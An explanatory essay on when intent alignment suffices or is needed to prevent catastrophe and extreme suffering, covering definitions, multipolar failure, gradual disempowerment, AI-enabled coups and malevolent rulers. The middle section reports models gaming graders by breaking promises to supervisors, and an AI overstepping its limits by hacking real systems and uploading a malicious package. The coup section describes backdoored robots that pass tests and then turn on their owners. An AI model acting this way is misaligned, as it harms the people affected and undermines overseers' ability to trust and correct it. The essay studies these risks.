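# When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to prevent catastrophe and extreme suffering from advanced AI?

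## What is intent alignment, and what would it mean for it to be sufficient or necessary?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its overseer wants, where the overseer is the person or group it is meant to serve, such as a user, a company or a government. Much research on the safety of advanced AI aims at intent alignment, because an AI far more capable than people could do enormous damage if it pursued aims of its own. But intent alignment may not be sufficient, since an intent-aligned AI can serve a cruel overseer, and two intent-aligned AIs with different overseers can end up fighting each other. It is also unclear how much people could do to prevent the worst outcomes if they never achieved intent alignment. Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing extreme suffering, addressed both problems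 in a series of posts in 2022. The answers depend heavily on what one means by "sufficient" and "necessary".

### Motives, abilities and results

The usual definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared A to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. The assistant may misread an instruction or know too little about the world and still be aligned, because alignment in this sense depends on motives, not on knowledge or skill. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned.

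Mistakes of this sort can be more serious. Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of its water supply and asks it to save money without harming anyone. The AI switches to a cheaper treatment, unaware that the treated water draws lead out of the oldest pipes. Thousands of people fall ill, even though the AI was trying to do what the city wanted. Christiano's list of possible errors includes a worse one, in which an aligned AI tries to build an aligned successor but accidentally builds an unaligned one.

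The argument for this narrow definition is that it separates motive from competence, and motive seems more urgent. An AI that wants to help H has reason to find out what H wants and to check before doing anything irreversible. Greater ability makes such an AI more helpful, but makes one with hostile aims more dangerous. However, under this definition some very hard problems count as problems of competence. A helpful AI might give people power or temptations faster than their values can adjust, or offer them moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

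There is also no sharp line between being wrong about what H wants and pursuing something else. For example, an algorithm might infer a person's goals from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it will infer a goal that is nothing like the real one and act on it. It is unclear whether such an algorithm is still trying to do what the person wants. Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise", and thought "what H wants" was even harder to define than "trying".

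The definition also doesn't specify why the AI is trying to help. A hired worker does what the employer wants for a wage, and an AI might do the same for a reward. Some people would call that alignment. But when asking whether alignment prevents catastrophe, it seems better to require that the AI wants to help as an end in itself, because an AI that helps only for a reward may stop helping if the reward ends.

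Other definitions look at results. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, calls an AI "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that we would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. This is closer to what people ultimately care about, but it doesn't distinguish a treacherous AI from a clumsy one, and it makes almost any research that improves AI competence count as alignment research. Hubinger therefore splits impact alignment into two parts, both defined by the AI's "behavioral objective". This is roughly the goal an ideal observer would infer from unlimited observation of the AI's behavior. An AI is intent-aligned if perfect pursuit of that goal would lead to nothing we would judge bad. It has capability robustness if it performs well by that goal's standard in deployment, even in situations unlike its training. Hubinger argues that an AI with both properties is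 impact aligned. An AI might also be impact aligned without having both, for example because it is too weak to do harm.

On this scheme, the AI at the waterworks has intent alignment but lacks capability robustness. A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* found the scheme less clear for an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous unaligned AI. The researcher means well and may be excellent at the job, so it is hard to see how they lack capability robustness. One could say they performed terribly by their own standards, since they never wanted this result, but then "performs well" means "makes no catastrophic mistakes", and Hubinger's implication is true by definition. If "performs well" has its ordinary meaning of general competence, the implication is false.

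The definitions also differ in whom the AI must be aligned with, which matters more for what follows. Christiano's definition concerns one overseer, H, while Hubinger's concerns alignment "with humans" and what "we" would judge to be bad. An AI that faithfully serves a warlord is aligned in Christiano's sense but not in Hubinger's. Hubinger's implication therefore holds for Christiano's definition only if we also assume that what the overseer wants is not itself catastrophic. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni use Hubinger's split but, like Christiano, think of each AI as having its own overseer.

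### Catastrophe and s-risk

Here, a catastrophe means an outcome that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. The best-known route is what Joe Carlsmith calls loss of control in the opening essay of a 2025 series on solving the alignment problem. In this scenario, rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, "with humans sidelined, or dead". This could happen without any one AI planning it, because many AIs with different motives could go rogue separately and keep competing with each other while people lose power to all of them. Carlsmith counts an AI as rogue only if neither its user nor its designer intended the behaviour, so an AI subjugating a country on its owner's orders would not be loss of control, though it may well be a catastrophe.

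An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes three kinds. Incidental s-risks are by-products of activities pursued for other reasons. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives factory farming as a smaller precedent, since the animals' suffering is a by-product of producing meat cheaply. Agential s-risks arise when somebody causes suffering on purpose, as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology might. Natural s-risks can arise without a powerful agent. Wild animals, which make up the great majority of sentient beings on Earth, suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and the Center for Reducing Suffering applies the term to such suffering on an astronomical scale.

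The two dangers overlap but are not the same. If everyone died painlessly, that would be a catastrophe but not an s-risk. A prosperous civilisation firmly under human control could spread industrial animal farming over many planets, causing vast suffering without any human catastrophe. Intent alignment directly helps prevent loss of control, since an AI that is trying to do what its overseer wants will not take control from the overseer. It does much less by itself to prevent suffering, because an aligned AI's efforts to do so depend on how much its overseer cares, or would care if asked.

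### Logic, probability and useful work

In the strict logical sense, intent alignment is sufficient to prevent a bad outcome if the two can never occur together, and necessary if the outcome can never be avoided without it. It is not sufficient in this sense, because an aligned AI could accidentally build a hostile successor. Nor is it necessary, because Carlsmith lists ways to stay safe that do not depend on AIs having good motives. People could "avoid" the alignment problem by building no superintelligent agents, meaning AIs that act on their own and far outdo human experts at nearly every mental task. Or they could "handle" it by building such agents and using them only for, say, mathematical research in very restrictive surroundings. These options may be expensive or hard to keep up under competition, but they are possible, which is enough to show that intent alignment is not strictly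 necessary.

What people usually want to know is how likely the bad outcome is. Write "bad" for a catastrophe or an s-risk that comes true, and "aligned" for the event that the most powerful AIs are intent-aligned. Then

P(bad) = P(aligned) × P(bad given aligned) + P(not aligned) × P(bad given not aligned).

In a probabilistic sense, intent alignment is sufficient if the probability of a bad outcome with it is acceptably low, and necessary if the probability without it is unacceptably high. Both judgements need a threshold, and people set it differently. Most of us would consider a five per cent chance of losing human civilisation far too high, even if the alternative were much worse.

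Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Let P(aligned) be 0.6, P(bad given aligned) 0.05 and P(bad given not aligned) 0.2. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. There are three ways to bring it down:

| Change | Total risk afterwards | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| P(aligned) rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| P(bad given aligned) falls from 0.05 to 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
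| P(bad given not aligned) falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Raising P(aligned) by 0.1 reduces the total risk by 0.1 times the difference between the two conditional risks, or 0.1 × 0.15. Halving a conditional risk reduces the total risk by half of that conditional risk times the probability of the case it applies to. With these numbers, halving the risk that follows failure achieves the most, but the order can easily change. If P(aligned) were 0.9, halving the risk that remains after success would reduce the total risk by 0.0225, and halving the risk that follows failure would reduce it by only 0.01. The two reductions are equal when P(aligned) is 0.8. The table also leaves out how hard each change would be, and nobody knows whether halving the danger from misaligned AIs is easier or harder than raising P(aligned) by 0.1.

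The formula is always true arithmetically, but using it to predict the effect of an intervention assumes that one term can change while the others stay fixed. Suppose alignment is more likely in worlds where developers are careful, and careful developers also avoid wars. P(bad given aligned) would then be low partly because of that care, and a technique that aligned the AIs of reckless developers would bring a smaller benefit than one would calculate from the formula. The formula also doesn't imply that the risk is higher when alignment fails than when it succeeds. That may be true for catastrophe but not for some kinds of suffering, so each outcome needs its own estimates.

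Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni use "sufficient" and "necessary" in a third way, to ask whether technical work aimed specifically at conflict between AIs makes a difference beyond work on alignment. For them, intent alignment is sufficient if aligned AIs, with the abilities they would very probably have by then, would avoid any conflict that their overseers would reject on reflection. It is necessary if nobody can reduce the risk of conflict in an AI once alignment has failed. If it were both, work aimed at conflict would be redundant, because alignment would prevent such conflict if it succeeded, and nobody could reduce the risk if it failed. The work is worth doing only if intent alignment is insufficient or unnecessary, and if capable AIs won't always find a way to avoid conflicts that would do them great harm.

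"Necessary" here means necessary for an intervention to work, not necessary for the world to go well. In terms of the formula, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether research on conflict can lower P(bad given aligned), P(bad given not aligned), or both. This sense of "necessary" can give a different answer from the one based on probability. Suppose misaligned AIs bring a 0.2 chance of disaster and some change in their training would cut it to 0.1. Someone who finds 0.1 intolerable would still call alignment necessary, but in the sense used in the 2022 series it is not, because the change in training would reduce the risk without it. Similarly, someone might call alignment sufficient because they accept a risk of 0.05 from aligned AIs, and still agree that research could lower it to 0.04.

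The series also leaves out overseers who order their AIs into plainly unjustified conflicts, on the grounds that technical work on AIs cannot change human motives. That is reasonable for its purpose, but an answer to whether alignment prevents catastrophe has to account for those overseers. The series predicts that few people will deny that conflict research could matter in principle, and that most disagreement will be over quantities, such as how likely different conflicts are and how well a given measure would work.

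### How far the models of 2026 are from intent alignment

P(aligned) is not close to 1, so the risk of failing to align AI deserves attention as well as the risk that remains after success. Part of the evidence concerns reward-seeking. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training favours whatever scores well. A model may learn to pursue high scores instead of the developer's aim. While the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves identically to one that pursues the developer's aim.

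To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models to believe that the grader rewards something different from what the developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prizes honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration,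 a late version was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

These versions had no safety training, and most of the tests involved coding, so the percentages do not carry over to the models people use. The more general worry, as Højmark and colleagues point out, is that a reward-seeker may score very well on alignment tests because it is good at working out what a test rewards. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence about P(aligned).

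Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds evidence from outside the laboratory. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the repository most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

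Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly during this episode that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the model was able to recognise that the system was real, but reasoned its way around the evidence in order to finish the task. If it had simply been wrong, the failure would have been one of competence. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of the evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When they reran the episode with stronger signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the willingness to do harm for the sake of the task recklessness. It treats both as misalignment. Both are hard to place in a scheme that sorts failures into motive and ability, because the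 model's motive seems to have distorted its judgement.

The misconduct was narrow, however. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation with other AIs and no attempt to hide anything, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the later Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and some of the models correctly believed the scene was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

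Part of the cause was Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 that it trained during development. One was trained on exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task is legitimately blocked, and the other was not. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A later experiment with more of them noticeably reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic believes present methods can probably deal with the specific failures it found, but it calls making far more powerful future models robustly aligned "an unsolved technical challenge".

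## Is it enough that every AI serves its own overseer?

Suppose developers solve that problem, and every powerful AI tries to do what its own overseer wants. A company's AI serves the company, a government's AI serves the government, and no AI serves humanity as a whole. Some alignment researchers think people would then avoid most catastrophes, because the overseers want to live and their AIs would help them survive. Others think competition between the overseers could still lead to catastrophe for everyone.

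### The case that it would be enough

AIs that serve their overseers would not seize power for themselves, and they would warn their overseers about dangers ahead. Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that such warnings would change how governments behave. If a leader's own AI won't lie about approaching extinction, the leader will learn that an unregulated race is likely to kill everyone, leaders included. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two fifths of the world's output, and AI and computing were more concentrated still. These few governments could force companies to slow down and still stay ahead of everyone else, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction.

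Besides checking with its overseer before irreversible steps, an aligned AI could help overseers reach agreements with each other. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the states that host them. These people are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Cooperation can be stable in such games because cheaters face retaliation in later rounds.

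Even without agreements, an aligned AI could protect its overseer's share of the world's wealth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, bases this claim on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that an aligned AI can use whatever methods a selfish AI uses to gain resources, and then let its overseer decide how to spend them. Someone who starts with one per cent of the world's wealth and saves it should end up with roughly one per cent.

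This assumes that overseers want to prevent the harm, consult their AIs about it, and act on what they hear. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that better advice would make leaders much wiser. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. An AI that serves a leader who hates bad news might stop delivering it, and arguably it would still be doing what the leader wants.

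The warning must also come early enough for overseers to consider it before a faster rival overtakes them. The AIs must be competent at forecasting what thousands of AIs will do together, which is harder than running one company well. Their mistakes should also be reasonably independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how a single unusual input can lead many similar agents to the same wrong conclusion at once, all with high confidence. To a person monitoring them, this looks like agreement. If ten governments get their advice from versions of one model, ten reassuring forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

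### The production web

The best-known argument that competition could defeat alignment comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains several stories in which humanity dies out even though no single person or AI is the cause.

The main scenario begins when technology companies sell software that analyses a business's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including some conflict resolution, and eventually it replaces even some chief executives. Companies that keep human managers fall behind.

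Automated companies make deals faster than others, so they trade more and more with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, until the group, called the "production web", needs nothing from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

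For a while people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Antitrust law doesn't help either, because it depends on harm to consumers, who are enjoying the low prices. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

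Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and get rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who leads.

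Competitive pressure to produce keeps the production web going. If one company slows down to protect people, a faster one takes its business, so aligning or shutting down a particular AI may only change which company does the damage. Critch therefore recommends that developers make sure all the agents have strong enough preferences against pushing people aside, and that societies also reduce the competitive pressure by finding more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with each other.

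The variants illustrate the idea, but they are weak evidence that the real economy works this way, since Critch chose how each one ends. They all assume that the most efficient companies win fairly quickly. As one early reader objected, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a business they dislike.

### Are the companies in the story aligned?

Christiano's main objection was that these companies are not aligned with anyone. An aligned company would also automate, trade with the web and produce as efficiently as possible, because that makes its shareholders richer. But it would then use the proceeds for what the shareholders want, which includes having air to breathe. If oxygen were running short, its AI would work as hard at securing oxygen as at building factories, and it would have explained the problem to the board long before then. Christiano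 also noted that Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from early training, which sounds like a description of misalignment.

Critch answered that the boards themselves would give up control. At first, the AI that runs a company meets regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. When the board notices that the meetings slow the company down, it tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes it harder for them to try.

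Honest advice might not be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred companies could each raise their profits by dropping the meetings, but each one that does so adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would ruin them all. A board's AI truthfully reports that the board's own decision adds only 0.1 points, and the board decides that the profit is worth the risk. If all hundred boards reason this way, they add ten points of risk, yet every one of them might have said no if asked whether all hundred companies should drop the meetings.

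Christiano was not persuaded. He would call it a "paradigm example" of misalignment if an AI kept its board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants. He would say the same of an AI that gives its owner's property back only if the owner checks on it every day.

Part of this dispute is about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating near-perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. The comparison holds if each decision is slightly less aligned than the one before and nothing corrects the loss. But an AI that wants to serve its board has reason to look for such errors and fix them.

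On the definition used here, an AI that warns its board and then obeys is aligned, since it is trying to do what the board wants. But then it is hard to see what causes the drift. Without meetings, the AI knows less about the board's wishes and will make more mistakes, but it would still know that people want air. Competition among aligned companies could plausibly cause hasty decisions and serious accidents that all of them regret. For the companies to keep competing until everyone is dead, it seems that either their AIs' motives must change or people must keep accepting dangers that their AIs can describe to them.

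Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while a more humane owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that the humane owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. That estimate seems too high, because if everyone earns the same rate of return, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested. The humane owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so the share falls by less than a third.

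This calculation covers only the money spent on people, but Critch worried that companies indifferent to people would also be faster and more productive. Suppose humane owners reinvest as much as everyone else but earn a rate of return a fifth lower. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, their wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^0.8, or about 1,600, and their share of total wealth falls by 84%. A lasting difference in returns is much more dangerous than a modest difference in spending.

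Christiano kept asking why there should be such a difference. Critch imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency makes the society more productive, and the other society creates a similar faction to keep up. No single step is alarming enough for regulators to act. Eventually the two factions cooperate with each other better than the societies do, and take over. Christiano asked for a concrete example, such as why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate so well. An American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese firms would lose business, so competition should eliminate firms like that. Critch replied that two companies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but it doesn't explain why they would do so at their owners' expense.

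Christiano's position depends on an AI being able to act quickly and with little supervision while still pursuing its owner's ends, so that alignment is only a small competitive disadvantage. Critch's depends on close supervision remaining both necessary and expensive, and on boards and governments failing to agree to pay for it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for an alignment newsletter, thought the story would no longer seem very likely if people fixed either alignment or coordination, both of which fail in it.

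Critch gave at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would lead to accidental human extinction this century, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power. But the 10% includes worlds where the AIs are poorly aligned, so it does not measure the risk that remains after alignment. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove the great majority of the risk, because competition is dangerous mainly when it leads people to give badly aligned AIs too much freedom. The United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks with aligned AIs advising them, but Shulman thought they probably wouldn't.

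### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well only because they depended on people taking part. If machines can do nearly everything better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to represent citizens whose work it no longer taxes. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment and think it could end in human extinction.

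Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats it as the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned with its user and developer, unless something more dramatic goes wrong first, and calls it unlikely that humans would survive for long afterwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents together. In its example, businesses adopt AI widely, and people lose their jobs and can't afford what they need to live. That could happen even if every AI were perfectly obedient, and the suggested remedies mostly concern how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

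Davidson doubts that this process would disempower everyone. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition would push the wages down towards the cost of running an AI, because it is easy to make more AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners could also have truthful AIs invest for them and warn them of trouble. Davidson accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI, but guesses that they are a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

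This defence of alignment is weaker than it appears, because it is already a catastrophe if most people permanently have no wages, little capital and no influence over the state, even if a few thousand owners remain as powerful as ever. Greenblatt's argument has the same weakness, because it concerns people keeping the share they already have, and many people have almost nothing. Greenblatt expects aligned AIs to keep humanity alive, but allows that power could become extremely unequal and that industry might destroy most of the biosphere.

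Kulveit replied to Davidson that whether gradual disempowerment requires misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts among those wants without egregious mistakes, Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can still happen. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection, then he thinks disempowerment does require misalignment. Intent alignment is much closer to the first meaning.

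It also matters exactly whom an AI serves. Kulveit expects that a government's AIs would serve the state as an institution, and that the people formally in charge would end up approving whatever the AIs had decided. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name. Kings once had a large say in what it collected and how the money was spent, but now they have practically none. If the AIs instead served a particular person, such as the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship.

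However, one reader objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown too. If humans lost power to AIs the way these kings did, it would be in a violent takeover, which aligned AIs would not attempt. The example does show that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is poor evidence that rulers give up real power without noticing.

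Davidson also tried to make the best case for disempowerment in a world where companies know how to align AI. In this scenario, companies could build truthful AIs but prefer to sell flattering ones, because customers like them more and truthful ones make the company look bad. Eventually even executives and officials have no AI that will tell them where things are heading. The few people who insist on the truth can protect their own wealth, but they hold less than 1% of the total and lose every vote. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, though still not a very large threat. AIs have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and companies would have good reason to use honest versions themselves. The AIs in this scenario may also not count as aligned, because they serve the company that sells them better than the people who use them.

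Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, which applies whether or not the AIs are aligned. Scenarios like Kulveit's, he argues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas organised groups have often changed how a technology developed. That history makes a smooth slide less likely, but the alternative may not be peaceful. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause major social conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it.

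### When alignment would withstand competition

The first condition is that having an AI serve people puts its owner at little disadvantage, now or later. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines two competing teams of people and AIs, where only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. The co-author predicts that Team A will survive, but without its humans in power. Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, Team B's AI can pursue power exactly as Team A's does and leave the final decisions about the resources to people. Keeping the humans safe in the meantime would take a tiny fraction of the team's resources.

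Delay is a bigger disadvantage. In Greenblatt's version of the contest, B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If B needs no extra time for alignment, it wins half the time. If B has to spend an extra month on alignment, with a 50% chance of success, it stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month. The chance of that is one in three, so B's chance of winning with an aligned AI is one in six. Greenblatt sees this as a one-time disadvantage, while Kulveit's co-author expects such disadvantages to recur. If they do, each round eliminates more of the careful competitors.

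The co-author adds that people also need good evidence that an AI is aligned before they can safely trust it, and gathering that evidence may be slow and expensive even if the AI is perfectly aligned. Competitors who skip the checks will move ahead. An honest AI might even tell its overseers that it can build a successor that would probably win the race but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The overseers could agree, and they would then face a 10% chance of a misaligned successor even though the AI had warned them and asked permission.

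The people able to stop the process must also see the harm coming and expect to suffer from it. Shulman thought the danger would resemble nuclear war, which leaders have strong selfish reasons to avoid. If it is more like climate change, where the damage is slow and falls largely on other people, truthful forecasts may achieve much less. Davidson argues that a gradual process at least gives people time to study it and respond, with powerful AIs to help them. But a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AIs take over afterwards. Kulveit's co-author thinks people would make such deals, and that each deal would put pressure on others to do the same.

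Property and borders need to stay secure as well, because a person's share of the world's wealth is worth little if a stronger power can take it. Aligned AIs might not prevent wars between their overseers, and bargaining could fail even when every side wants a settlement.

Finally, enough people must own or control something that matters after their work has lost its value. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI and give everyone a sum that they would have to invest, and from which they could spend only the yearly returns. This would give everyone a lasting income that didn't depend on a new decision each year to share the wealth. It would also spread power more widely than leaving ownership as it is. But as Kulveit points out, taxes and property rights both depend on the state to enforce them, so those incomes would be only as safe as people's influence over the state.

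## What if the people an AI serves want the harm, or do not mind it?

An intent-aligned AI would work as hard on a massacre as on anything else its overseer wanted, because the definition of intent alignment puts no limit on what an overseer may want. Honest warnings don't help much if the overseer wants the harm. Suppose a ruler asks how to clear a rebellious province, and the AI warns that the plan would kill everyone who lives there. If the ruler wants them dead, the warning only confirms that the plan will work.

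Better alignment can therefore make a bad overseer more dangerous. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would create catastrophic risks even if it always tried to do what its operators wanted. The main reason is how much power it would give them.

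### Seizing power with obedient AIs

Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs help from many people, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for this help, even in established democracies.

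They describe several ways it could happen. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could secretly train military robots to be loyal to him or her. The robots would pass the army's tests, then turn on the government after deployment. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest AIs to themselves and use the AIs' superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

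The robots in the second scenario are perfectly aligned with the person who trained them, though badly misaligned with the army that bought them. Research that makes AIs more reliably loyal would make this plot more likely to succeed, unless researchers also get better at detecting hidden loyalties.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* doubted that a human coup would make a takeover by the AIs themselves less likely. The plotters have to give their AIs enough power to overthrow a government, and they can't easily use other people to keep the AIs in check while they do it. If the AIs were only pretending to be loyal, a successful coup would leave them in control of the country.

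### Cruel and fanatical rulers

How much suffering follows a coup depends on who takes power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry most about people with very high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating others for gain). They tend to want power more than most people do, and may be better at getting it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits, and several of the worst atrocities in history happened under their rule.

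Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had had aligned AGI and could have lived forever by copying his mind into a computer. Nobody would have been left to restrain his sadism, so Althaus and Baumann consider this scenario an s-risk, as well as a permanent loss of any better future.

The historical evidence for their view is suggestive but not strong. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does, and historians probably look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge both problems but reply that personality plausibly makes a substantial difference at least in autocracies, where rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew used their power to much better effect. Their argument about AI could hold even if cruel leaders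 were no worse on average, because it requires only that one of them could gain lasting control.

A ruler could also cause extreme suffering out of conviction. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and several co-authors judge that fanatical ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. Some agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. People who gave all three answers made up 11–14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

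Agreeing with a statement about hell in an online survey takes no effort, and the samples were not representative, so we can't infer from the figures how many people would build one. But a ruler with obedient AIs might not need much effort to build one either.

Some proposals would have an AI do what its overseer would want after learning more and thinking for longer. That might help if the overseer is merely mistaken. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of a theocratic leader who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of having opponents tortured and executed. Learning the truth would destroy everything that gave his life meaning, and if he wants to be a better person, he probably wants to be more devout. An AI that worked out what he would want on reflection might therefore act much as he would order it to now.

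One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* thought the real danger was unequal power. The reader's example was the Mongols, who were tolerant about religion but slaughtered their neighbours because they had a much better way of fighting. The reader concluded that people should spread power as widely as possible, because even a benevolent ruler's values may change. The reply was that wars are more likely between equals, and that someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to torture anyone forever. Both views seem partly right, since unequal power explains how rulers get away with atrocities and their values determine whether the suffering stops once they have won.

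### Suffering as a by-product

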